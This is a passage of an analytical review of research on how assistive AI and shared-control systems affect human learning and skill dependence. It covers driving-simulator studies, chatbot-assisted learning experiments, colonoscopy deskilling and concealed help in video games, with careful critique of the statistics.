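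The replication compares one kind of instruction with others, and every child received some, so it does not show that help is useless. It also tests a rather mechanical version of contingency. The tutors applied the rule correctly 68.9 per cent of the time, about the same as in 1978, so nobody has yet tested what happens when a tutor follows it without lapses, as software could. Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* reports Smit's view that scaffolding depends on timing and dosing that the simple rule leaves out. David Wood had come to a similar view 25 years after the original experiment. Hendrick quotes him as writing, about when to step in, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore".

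Even so, the result should lower our confidence in any system justified by scaffolding theory. The best-known experiment in favour of fitted help has now failed to replicate in a much larger study. The 2010 review found few studies of whether scaffolding works, although it described those few as encouraging.

### How much help to give

In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven, who studied computer tutors for school subjects, named the underlying problem the assistance dilemma. A tutor's help lets a stuck student move on but takes away some of the thinking, while withholding help leaves the thinking to the student, who may stay stuck. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* argues that researchers have to find the level of help that suits a given goal and what a student already knows, because neither side of this long-running debate will prove entirely right.

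McLaren's *The Assistance Dilemma and Discovery Learning* compares three levels of help for 87 college students using a virtual chemistry laboratory. Some students explored with no hints and hardly any feedback. Others could ask for hints, and the software corrected them only if they went badly wrong. The rest had to follow a prescribed series of steps. All three groups later did about equally well on problems close to those they had practised, but the students who could ask for hints did better on two open questions about the underlying ideas. Comments from the other two groups suggest why. One student who had worked without help wrote "It makes me feel really stupid", and one who had followed the steps compared the exercise to "communist chemistry".

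The evidence for the middle level is weaker than it looks. McLaren gives a *p*-value of 0.007 for the open questions, but the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.027. The researchers also excluded seven students for very low scores on the final test, which could distort the comparison if one kind of help produced more low scorers than another. They had the students for only one class period, so they could not test them again later.

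The advantage of the middle level was clearest among students who had started with high scores. McLaren suggests that these students were better at judging when to ask for a hint. When a system silently alters a person's situation, the person doesn't choose when to get help, so the system needs a way to detect when they would do better without it.

### Letting small mistakes through

Engineers who design shared control, in which a machine combines its input with a person's, long measured success by how well the two performed together. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), by Bragg and Brunskill, proposes "learning-compatible performance support", assistance that keeps performance high while promoting learning or preserving a skill. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, leaves minor mistakes alone and tends to block serious ones.

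In *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the software compares the expected total reward, Q, of the person's choice with that of the best available choice. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the software may replace the person's action with the best one, with a probability proportional to the gap. Suppose the best move when landing a spacecraft is worth 100 points, the threshold is 10, and the chance of an override equals the gap divided by 100. A slightly clumsy move worth 95 goes through. If the pilot fires the wrong engine near the ground, a move worth 20, the software overrides it 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, the move goes through and the pilot sees the result.

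This kind of help fades without a schedule, because a pilot who makes fewer serious mistakes triggers fewer overrides. It also lets the pilot see the results of small errors, which the experiments on guidance suggest a learner needs. But the help fades only if the pilot improves, and someone who learns that the software usually catches bad mistakes has less reason to stop making them. The algorithm also needs a good estimate of the value of every action, and it assumes that the pilot learns in the same way as a particular kind of reinforcement-learning program. Engineers can meet both conditions in a simple game with a simulated pilot, but much less easily with a person in a car.

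### Practising one control at a time

The Z-COACH system avoids modelling how people learn. Instead, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, had people drive a simulated racing circuit alone and with help, and used the difference to decide what each should practise. For each skill *z*, the system calculates

zpd(*z*) = Σᵢ *p*(*z*, *i*) × (score with help on section *i* − score alone on section *i*),

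where *p*(*z*, *i*) measures how strongly section *i* of the track calls for skill *z*. Suppose help improves a driver's score by 10 points on a section with weights of 0.9 for throttle and 0.1 for braking, and by 2 points on a section with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Throttle then scores 9.4 and braking 2.6, so the driver practises throttle.

During practice, the machine supplied 80 per cent of the input for every control except the one being practised, which it left entirely to the driver. Someone working on throttle had full control of it while the car did most of the steering and braking. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a machine takes over whatever a person does badly. It is more like a balance bike, which has no pedals so that a child can concentrate on balancing.

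The study had 50 participants, mostly students, none of whom had driven on a racetrack. Srivastava and colleagues used the first 20 to check the method of choosing a skill and randomly assigned the other 30 to practise for five minutes either with Z-COACH or on their own. Everyone drove two unaided laps at the start and three at the end. Lap times fell by an average of 29 seconds in the Z-COACH group and 11 in the self-practice group. The Z-COACH group also crossed lane lines or left the track 33.5 fewer times than at the start, compared with 3.4 fewer for the self-practice group, and drove more smoothly, while the self-practice group became slightly jerkier. All three differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The share of laps finished within the time limit rose by 28 percentage points with Z-COACH and 7 with self-practice, but this difference is less certain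 because the margins of error overlap.

In this experiment, people who practised with a machine partly in control drove better without it than people who practised alone. But they knew that the car was assisting them, and the screen told them which skill to work on, while the self-practice group received no such advice. Five minutes spent thinking about the throttle might help a novice even without the car's assistance, but no group tried this. No group practised a randomly chosen skill either, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from choosing the skill well and how much came from focusing on a single skill.

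One participant who worked on steering reported struggling throughout and feeling no better at it, but in the final laps was sure their steering had improved. On average, drivers rated the practice help as more challenging than the earlier all-round help and about equally helpful.

### Steering people towards states they can learn from

Srivastava went on to lead the work on Proximal State Nudging, which adjusts help from moment to moment. The "nudging" is physical, since the software moves the vehicle, whereas a nudge in the ordinary sense changes how someone presents a choice. It starts from the standard blending formula,

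π_shared(*a* | *s*) = α π_expert(*a* | *s*) + (1 − α) π_student(*a* | *s*),

where π is a policy, *a* an action, *s* a state, and α a number from 0 to 1 that sets the machine's share. With α at 0.8, the machine supplies four-fifths of the steering.

The software then estimates how much a person stands to learn in each state. It takes the reward to expect from that state with help and subtracts the reward to expect without it:

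φ(*s*) = E[*R* | from *s*, with help] − E[*R* | from *s*, alone].

Srivastava and colleagues call this learnability. The gap is small when a state is too easy, because the person does well either way, and it should also be small when a state is too hard, because the person does badly either way. The promising states lie in between, so the method uses the gap as a numerical measure of Vygotsky's zone.

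To choose where to take the person next, the software compares several short routes and scores each route τ by

*J*(τ) = *w*₁ × (average φ along τ) + *w*₂ × *R*(τ),

with both weights at 0.5 in the experiments. A safe line through a bend with an average learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9 scores 0.55. A wider line with a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6 scores 0.65, so the software takes the driver wide. It gives up a little performance to put them where they have something to practise.

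Finally, the software reduces its own share where learnability is high:

α′ = α(1 − φ(*s*)).

Srivastava and colleagues reason that people can connect a result with their own actions only when the machine is doing little. The table shows the effect with α at 0.8 and invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Situation | Expected score alone | Expected score with help | Learnability | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
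| A straight the driver has mastered | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| A bend the driver usually gets wrong | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| A spin that even the machine rarely saves | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

At the bend, the driver does 84 per cent of the steering and sees the result of their own choices. On the straight, the machine keeps 76 per cent of the control although the driver hardly needs it. (The exact values depend on how designers scale the gap. The standard S-shaped function that Srivastava and colleagues mention turns a gap of zero into 0.5, so a mastered state would score near zero only after a further adjustment.)

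If the driver masters the bend and the software updates its estimates, learnability there falls from 0.80 to 0.05 and the machine's share rises from 0.16 to 0.76. Help therefore increases as the person improves, which is the opposite of fading. This need not ruin the skill, because a driver who got rusty would do worse alone, the gap would widen, and the machine would hand control back. But the software could detect the decline only if the driver regularly drove unaided, and the help would never end by itself. Under Pea's definition, it would count as scaffolding only if somebody switched it off.

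Other designers tie the help directly to skill, reducing it as the learner improves. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) describes software that teaches people to land a drone and sorts them into four stages of learning. One of the rewards used to train the software is 1.0 for assisting a learner at the first stage and falls at each later stage. Another is highest when a learner at the third or fourth stage lands without assistance and finds it easy. If the learner is under heavy strain, the reward is higher for assisting than for leaving them alone. A rule like this needs an estimate of skill from unaided attempts, because good landings with assistance could make a learner seem ready for less help too soon.

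### Simulated pilots and real drivers

Srivastava and colleagues first tested Proximal State Nudging on simulated students learning Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. After 300 rounds, students trained with it landed better on their own than students trained with plain blending, Bragg and Brunskill's method, another form of shared control, or no help. They also crashed much less during training than students without help. The software updated its learnability estimates every 30 rounds. The researchers set α to only 0.1 because larger values made unaided landings worse without improving assisted ones.

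These students were reinforcement-learning programs, so the result is weak evidence about people. Sixty people then took part in two driving studies, 30 in racing and 30 in parking. In each study, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with plain blending at α = 0.8, and ten alone. Racing drivers had two unaided laps, two practice laps, then two unaided laps. Parking drivers had two unaided attempts, four practice attempts, then four unaided attempts, two from the familiar starting angle and two from a new one.

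The version that people used was simpler than the one in the game. The researchers estimated learnability in advance from other novices, using 50 racing demonstrations and 272 parking attempts, and kept the estimate fixed for the whole session. The help still depended on the driver's position and speed. For example, it would send a slower driver wide into a tight turn and steer a faster one towards the stretch after it. But it did not adjust to what each driver had already learned, so it was fitted to novices in general and did not fade with practice.

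The table compares Proximal State Nudging with each alternative. Gains are how much unaided driving improved from the first attempts to the last. An asterisk marks a difference that the researchers call statistically significant or strong.

| Measure | Against plain blending | Against practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in lap time | Larger, about 5 times* | Smaller* |
| Racing: gain in closeness to an expert's line | Larger | Larger* |
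| Racing: gain in smoothness | Larger | Larger* |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Low in both | Less than half as many* |
| Parking: gains from the familiar angle | Larger | Larger |
| Parking: gains from a new angle | Larger, more than 7 times* | Larger |
| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Fewer* |

People who practised alone improved their lap times the most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that they concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving. That may be so, but the drivers were told to complete each lap as quickly as possible, and practising alone worked best for that objective. Closeness to an expert's line is partly the researchers' objective, and it favours a method that guides drivers using expert routes. People who practised alone also had more collisions, which a novice might sensibly accept in a simulator, where they do no harm, but not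 on a real track.

In parking, plain blending was the safest way to practise. Proximal State Nudging led to more collisions than blending but fewer than practice alone, and it produced larger gains than either. Blending therefore suits someone who only needs to get the car parked today, but anyone who will have to park without help has some reason to choose Proximal State Nudging.

### What "up to 7x" means

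According to the paper's abstract, the method produced "up to 7x larger gains in unassisted skill" than standard blended control, with 50 per cent fewer collisions than unassisted practice. The sevenfold gain comes from the parking test at an unfamiliar angle and is relative to people who practised with a machine doing four-fifths of the work, not to people who practised alone. In racing, people trained with the method improved their lap times less than people who practised alone.

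A ratio also exaggerates the difference when the smaller number is close to zero. If practice makes one group park 7 seconds faster and another 1 second faster, the first has gained seven times as much. If the second group improves by only a tenth of a second, the ratio is 70, although the first group has learned the same amount. Plain blending probably teaches people little, so almost any method that teaches something will have a large ratio when compared with it.

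The new angle is nevertheless the most interesting part of the result because it tests transfer. People who had only memorised one sequence of turns should have struggled with it. Several people who practised with Proximal State Nudging described learning parking strategies, such as where to turn the wheel, while those who practised alone mostly mentioned getting used to the wheel's sensitivity. This may explain the result, since a strategy would carry over to a new angle better than a feel for the wheel, but remarks from ten people in each group are only weak evidence.

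### From one session to a lasting skill

Unlike most experiments on AI assistance, both driving studies included an unaided test and a group that practised without help. They support the claim that people can drive better alone shortly after a certain kind of assisted practice. It is unknown whether the improvement would last overnight, because participants took every test in a single session of about an hour.

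That delay matters because differences between groups may not appear until days later, as happened in Schmidt and Shapiro's timing experiment. People who practised alone in the racing study made more errors, and those errors may help them a week later even if they slow them down at first. Or drivers who had Proximal State Nudging may have found a strategy that they will remember longer than a feel for steering. The researchers' measurements fit either explanation, and they list longer studies of retention among the next steps.

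The drivers also had very little practice. Two laps of under three minutes each, or four attempts at parking, are enough to pick up a tip about where to brake but too few to form much of a habit, so the study could hardly have detected the reliance that might develop in someone who used such a car every day. The experiments compare how fast beginners improve. The paper's title refers to reducing "skill atrophy", but novices have little skill to lose.

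Each group also had only ten people. A comparison of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Smaller effects will usually be missed, and those that reach significance will tend to look bigger than they are. The two studies also include around eighteen comparisons between Proximal State Nudging and other methods, so on average about one would be significant by chance even if all the methods were equally effective. The pattern is too consistent for chance to explain all of it, but no single result in the table is reliable on its own.

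### Does the gap measure learning?

Even a large study with a test the next day would not show why the method worked, because learnability may not measure how much a person can learn. It is the gap between assisted and unaided reward, which shows how useful the help is. But a person can get a lot of help from a machine that does everything without learning anything.

The blending formula makes this plain for a single decision. Let *e* be the reward that the expert policy earns and *u* the reward that the person earns alone. When the machine chooses with probability α, the expected reward with help is α*e* + (1 − α)*u*. Subtracting *u* leaves

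φ = α(*e* − *u*).

In this simple case, learnability is the distance between the person and the expert multiplied by a constant, so it does not measure how fast the person would improve with practice. Suppose the machine always takes two bends correctly, while the driver takes the first correctly half the time and the second never. With α at 0.8, the first bend scores 0.4 and the second 0.8, yet the driver may well have more to gain from the next few laps at the first. The taper adds to the problem by cutting the machine's share to 0.16 at the second bend, where the driver always fails, but only to 0.48 at the first.

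Srivastava and colleagues expect states that are too hard for the student to score low on learnability, and in Lunar Lander they did. The machine supplied only a tenth of the input there, so it could seldom rescue a student from a bad position, and the score with help stayed low too. In the driving studies, the researchers estimated learnability with the machine supplying four-fifths of the input. At that strength, the machine can turn a position that is hopeless for the driver into a good result, and the gap between the scores with and without help will be large because the driver contributed so little. By contrast, a child who succeeds after a tutor's hint has still done the building, so the tutor learns something about the child from that success.

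Real driving involves long chains of decisions, in which one mistake leads to another and people react to the help, so the gap could carry more information than the formula suggests. The Z-COACH study offers some evidence that it does. A professional racing coach watched videos of 20 novices and ranked steering, braking and throttle in the order each novice should work on them. With the stronger form of help, the system's rankings agreed with the coach's more than 90 per cent of the time. Agreement fell significantly when the researchers replaced the assisted score with a constant, so people's driving with help provided information that their unaided driving did not.

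Agreement was lower with the weaker help (α = 0.05). Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the weak help frustrated the drivers. Another possible explanation is that, under the formula, a gap at 0.05 is only a sixteenth as large as a gap at 0.8, so it is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between laps. If so, designers have to choose between strong help, which gives a clear signal that is mostly about the machine, and weak help, which gives a signal about the person that is hard to detect.

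A coach's ranking is also an opinion about what someone should practise, and nobody checked it against what the novices later learned. In an experiment to test it, the same software could guide one group to states with a large gap and another to states with a small or average gap, giving both the same level of help. Both groups would then drive without help the next day. If the first group did no better, the benefit of Proximal State Nudging over plain blending would probably come from the taper, which lets people do more of the driving themselves.

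## Dependence: what happens when the help is taken away

A driver who parks well with a car's help and badly without it may never have learned to park, may have learned and forgotten, or may give up too soon when the car isn't helping. We might call the driver dependent in all three cases, but the problems have different remedies, and a gap between assisted and unaided performance doesn't prove that any of them has occurred.

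In many recent experiments, researchers gave people AI help and then took it away. The results are direct evidence about AI, but they apply to silent changes in a person's surroundings only by analogy, because most of the help came from chatbots and other tools that people could see and often had to ask for help.

### Four kinds of dependence

A person relies on help if they do better with it than without it. They depend on it only if using it has made their unaided performance worse. People who wear reading glasses, for example, rely on them, but the glasses don't make their eyes worse. A test for dependence therefore has to compare a person's unaided performance after using the help with what it would have been if they had never used it. Comparing their performance with and without the help only shows whether they rely on it.

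| What may have happened | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Relying on the help | Performance now with the help on and with it off |
| Failing to learn | Later unaided performance after practice with the help and after the same practice without it |
| Losing a skill | Change in unaided performance over a period with the help, alongside the change in people who never had it |
| Losing the will to persist | How often people give up on unaided tasks after practice with the help and after practice without it |

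Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, gives an invented example of software that helps people check facts. People who practised with the software later judge 70 per cent of new claims correctly without it, the same as people who practised alone. People who didn't practise judge 60 per cent correctly. Switching the software on adds another 20 percentage points. Its users rely on it, but they have learned as much as they would have by practising alone.

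MIT Media Lab describes a study in which people judged news items, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items without it, in three sessions over four weeks. According to Trattner, their accuracy on the new items fell from week to week. But the study had no comparison group that judged news without a chatbot over the same four weeks, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused the fall or people just got bored.

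### Learning less

A failure to learn is easiest to detect in people who start without the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half the programmers, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

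The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 per cent of the maximum score, although the paper gives 17 per cent. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the chatbot. The gap was widest on quiz questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, so they had practised this skill. The chatbot group missed that practice, as learners do when a robot keeps their hand on the line.

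Scores varied with how people used the chatbot. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so curiosity may explain both the better questions and the higher scores.

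*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, found a similar loss in school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students took part, according to AI for Education's *Impact of GenAI on Learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, one with a version that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers, and one with only a textbook and notes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. During practice, the ordinary chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and the guided group 127 per cent higher. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that on an exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the guided group's scores did not differ significantly from the textbook group's.

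The guided version seems to have prevented most of the harm, and people often cite it as the solution. Its users scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but had no clear advantage in the exam, so nearly all of the gain depended on having the AI's help.

### Changing the price of help

People who ask for a lot of help may differ from those who don't, so Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how tempting the help was. They analysed results from 124 adults who solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. In each puzzle, people used five clues to put six objects in order. Clicking the help button revealed one object's correct place. People earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost points for each click, 0.1 in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group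 had no button.

People who paid the lower price clicked 6.67 times on average, and those who paid the higher price clicked 3.33 times. Wu and colleagues scored each person by the number of objects they placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last stages, this score rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with higher-priced help and 1.32 in the group with lower-priced help. All three groups improved, but the group with lower-priced help improved by about a third less than the group without help.

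Those differences are statistically significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, *p* < 0.10). The finding on speed is firmer. In the last stage, people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those offered expensive help and 92 for those offered none, with no difference in accuracy.

After the researchers adjusted for initial ability, the number of clicks did not predict how much a person improved, but the share of time spent working before first asking for help weakly predicted it. This suggests that help does less harm after a serious attempt, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to wait. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found that heavy users of AI did worse than comparable peers.

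Wu and colleagues also tested how well people's middle-stage scores predicted their final unaided scores. A single formula for all participants overestimated the final scores of people who had used the help by an average of 0.22 correct placements per minute, and underestimated the others' by 0.15. The people who had used the help averaged 3.42 in the final stage, so an employer who judged them by their assisted work would have overrated them by about 6 per cent.

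In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI raised people's scores while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Among 97 participants, those who scored higher with AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31), so choosing the best assisted performers for unaided work would have been worse than choosing at random.

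### Giving up sooner

Someone who solves fewer problems after losing help may know less or may be trying less. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate the two by giving people a button to skip questions. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people, in sessions of about 10 to 15 minutes. Some people had a chatbot that already had the solutions, so they only had to type "answer?" to get one. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more questions to do alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on right ones, so skipping only saved effort.

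In this table, the first figure in each pair is for people who had used the chatbot, and the second is for people who never had it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Experiment | Solved | Skipped | Solved, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | 71% and 83% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | 79% and 83% |
| Reading | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | 83% and 90% |

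People who had lost the chatbot skipped more questions and got fewer right among those they attempted, so giving up explains only part of the gap. They probably skipped the questions they found hardest, in which case the last column understates the difference in how well they could do the work.

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but the chatbot could solve those problems for anyone who had it. This removed 26 per cent of the group without AI but only 3 per cent of the group with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (*p* = 0.24). The reading experiment again found differences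 in both problems solved and skipping. There is fairly good evidence that people do worse straight after losing a chatbot, but mixed evidence that they give up more easily.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with a chatbot said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. People who had the chatbot but ignored it solved 89 per cent, far more than the 77 per cent in the group without one, although both had practised alone. People who ignore a chatbot must therefore differ from the average participant. People who ask it for answers may differ too, even though the groups had similar scores at the start, so these results don't show that asking for hints is safer than asking for answers.

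Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. But they tested everyone immediately, so the effect could also be a brief letdown after losing something convenient.

### Doctors before and after AI

A 15-minute session can hardly erase a skill that someone has practised for years. The best-known evidence that people can lose such a skill after using AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres where 19 experienced doctors examined patients' bowels with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

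In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations done without AI. In the three months after, the rate for such examinations was 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But other things changed besides the arrival of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The fall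 was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as we would expect if those rates were partly due to luck.

Examinations with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the rate before anyone had AI. If the doctors had lost some skill, the software may have made up for about half of the loss. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would have been low even if the doctors were as good as ever. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to compare these doctors with similar ones at centres that did not introduce AI over the same months, or choose at random which centres got it first.

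Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They knew when the software was off and may have made less effort on those days. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of 27.6 years. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest another possibility, "skill reallocation", in which doctors who trust software to spot growths spend more of their attention on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. In reply, the study's own team called it "hypothesis-generating". *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, draws the opposite lesson, as its title indicates.

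Skills fade when people stop using them. Trattner cites research on automated cockpits by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots' rarely practised skills had declined, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. Doctors' skills probably fade too, but the Polish records don't establish how much or how fast.

### Help that does no harm

In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had 189 people play a game in which they caught moving objects. Software suggested where some of them should click next during the first eight minutes, the last eight, or all sixteen, and the rest never saw suggestions. The suggestions improved scores while they lasted. When the suggestions stopped halfway through, scores fell, but not significantly below those of people who had played alone from the start. These players relied on the help without any detectable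 loss of learning, but they didn't learn anything extra from it.

Some of the published test statistics for that result don't match their *p*-values, which makes it hard to judge how large a loss the experiment could have missed. Karny and colleagues suggest that a fast game like this leaves little thinking to hand over. A player with suggestions still has to watch the objects, judge the timing and click, whereas a programmer can leave the whole task to a chatbot.

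Help can also improve learning for some people but not others. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a five-week physics experiment with 121 students who had to use software that recommended material. Low achievers who received AI hints improved by 0.67 standard deviations. High achievers made no significant progress, and their ability to direct their own studying declined by 0.48 standard deviations. Robotic guidance also tends to help beginners more than skilled people.

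A longer trial in chess clubs suggests that it matters who decides when help arrives. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes the trial, in which Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed more than 200 students for three months. All received tips at moments the software chose, and half could also ask for more, including the best next move. Students who couldn't ask for tips improved by 64 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for those who could. A difference remained when the researchers retested the students weeks later.

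Students who could ask for help did so about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by week 12, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Yet when researchers asked them which kind of training they would choose in future, 40 per cent said "no tips", the most popular answer (Glessmer, 2026). Glessmer also reports that both groups learned more than students outside the study, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned students to that comparison group.

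The trial does not isolate the effect of choice, because students who could ask for help also received more of it and could see complete solutions. The same amount and kind of help might do as much harm if software imposed it.

### What carries over to silent changes

In almost all of these studies, people could see the help, and in most they decided how much of it to use, which people can't do with help they don't notice.

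The loss from missed practice should carry over to AI that reshapes a person's environment, because the loss depends on whether the person does the work. If software silently corrects every steering error, the driver gets no more practice at correcting errors than a programmer whose chatbot fixes every bug. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from tools that act without a typed question, because people have to think about a task to ask about it. They didn't test this, but their reasoning would also apply to silent help, which requires no question.

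Studies of optional help may also understate the effect of silent help, which reaches everyone because nobody can decline it. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, 33 of the 82 people who had a help button never clicked it, but their groups' averages include their results. If help harms only those who use it, the harm per user in that experiment is about 1.7 times the average for everyone offered it.

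But many silent changes do much less of the task than a chatbot that writes the whole program. For example, a cook with a plate nearby still has to put the food on it. In that respect, these changes are more like the suggestions in Karny and colleagues' game, which did no detectable harm.

Neither the growing number of requests in the chess trial nor the advice to ask for hints instead of answers should carry over to silent help, because the learner can't request it. The system instead has to do what a sensible learner would do, such as waiting for a serious attempt before helping or giving no help on some problems. The chess trial gives some reason to think a system can do this well. So does the finding that drivers learned more from Proximal State Nudging than from plain blending, although they hadn't chosen when the car would help.

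The effect on persistence is the hardest to predict. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people come to expect instant answers, but someone who doesn't notice any help doesn't form that expectation. They may credit their success to their own ability and try harder when a task gets difficult. Or they may find a sudden run of failures more discouraging than people who know they have just lost a chatbot. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

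### If the help never goes away

If people will always have a form of help, it may not matter what they can do without it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the job of a memory and should count as part of Otto's mind. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook would be as unfair as testing someone else after damaging their brain.

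The argument fits some kinds of help better than others. Otto always carries the notebook, finds it easy to use, trusts what it contains, and at some point accepted each entry. (Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last condition is necessary.) A chatbot that someone consults every day may come close to meeting these conditions. Suppose instead that a helper gets Otto to the museum by quietly closing every wrong street. He arrives without having consulted anything and still doesn't know where the museum is, so the help has changed what happens to him without becoming part of how he thinks.

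The objection can also be made on practical grounds, without settling where the mind ends. Few adults can do long division quickly, but this rarely matters because they have calculators, and they use the time they save for other things. Pea took a similar view of permanent aids, and it is right for many of them, such as the to-do list that awards points. But the argument assumes that the help will be available, will cover whatever the person needs to do, and will be correct.

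Outages do not always justify keeping in practice without help. Suppose a job goes well 95 times in 100 with help. Without help, a worker who has always had it succeeds 40 times in 100, and one who has kept in practice succeeds 70 times. If the help fails for one job in 100, being in practice saves 0.3 jobs per 100. If staying in practice means doing 5 jobs in 100 without help, it loses 5 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 1.25 jobs. Practice is then worthwhile only if a failure during an outage does more than about four times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is unlikely for a to-do list but quite likely for a surgeon or a pilot, especially as automation often fails when conditions are already difficult. Professionals can also practise in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate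 checks of how well doctors perform with and without it.

New tasks are a more common problem. Liu and colleagues point out that pupils need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though fractions may look like something to leave to a calculator. A general-purpose chatbot weakens this argument, since it can help with the algebra too. But silent help usually covers fewer situations. A robot that rearranges one kitchen can't move the plates in another, and a car that corrects its driver's parking can't help when they rent a van.

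People also need some skill to check the helper. Anthropic, which published an account of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, argues that people will still have to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work. In the experiment, the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors. A second AI system could do some of this checking, and better systems will make fewer mistakes, but a helper such as the one in Yu and Ho's model can work perfectly towards a goal that isn't the person's. A cook who wants to practise knife work has to notice that the convenient plate is leading them away from it, and they can do that only if they know that someone is moving the plates.

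## Concealment: does it matter for learning that the person does not know?

Help is concealed if a person doesn't know of its presence or purpose while it acts on them. A cook who doesn't know that someone is moving the plates may still learn to plate first. Whether the secrecy wrongs the cook is a separate question. People can also be partly aware of help. Someone playing a shooting game may know that the game helps them aim, but not which shots it corrects. Telling people about help doesn't guarantee that they notice it, so an experiment that varies disclosure doesn't quite test the effect of awareness.

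Most of the evidence comes from video games, where hidden help is common, and from research on nudges. Very little of it measures learning.

### How not knowing could weaken learning

Aim assistance shows how a person could credit the wrong action. It uses Fitts's law, which Kostic, Kisic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aim Assistance in Video Games*. The time someone needs to move a pointer to a target rises with the difficulty, log₂(2*A*/*W*), where *A* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. An area cursor replaces the point at the centre of the crosshair with a larger area, and a shot hits if any part of that area touches the target. For a target 20 pixels wide and 400 pixels away, the difficulty is about 5.3. A circular cursor with a radius of 30 pixels makes the target in effect 80 pixels wide, which lowers the difficulty to 3.3.

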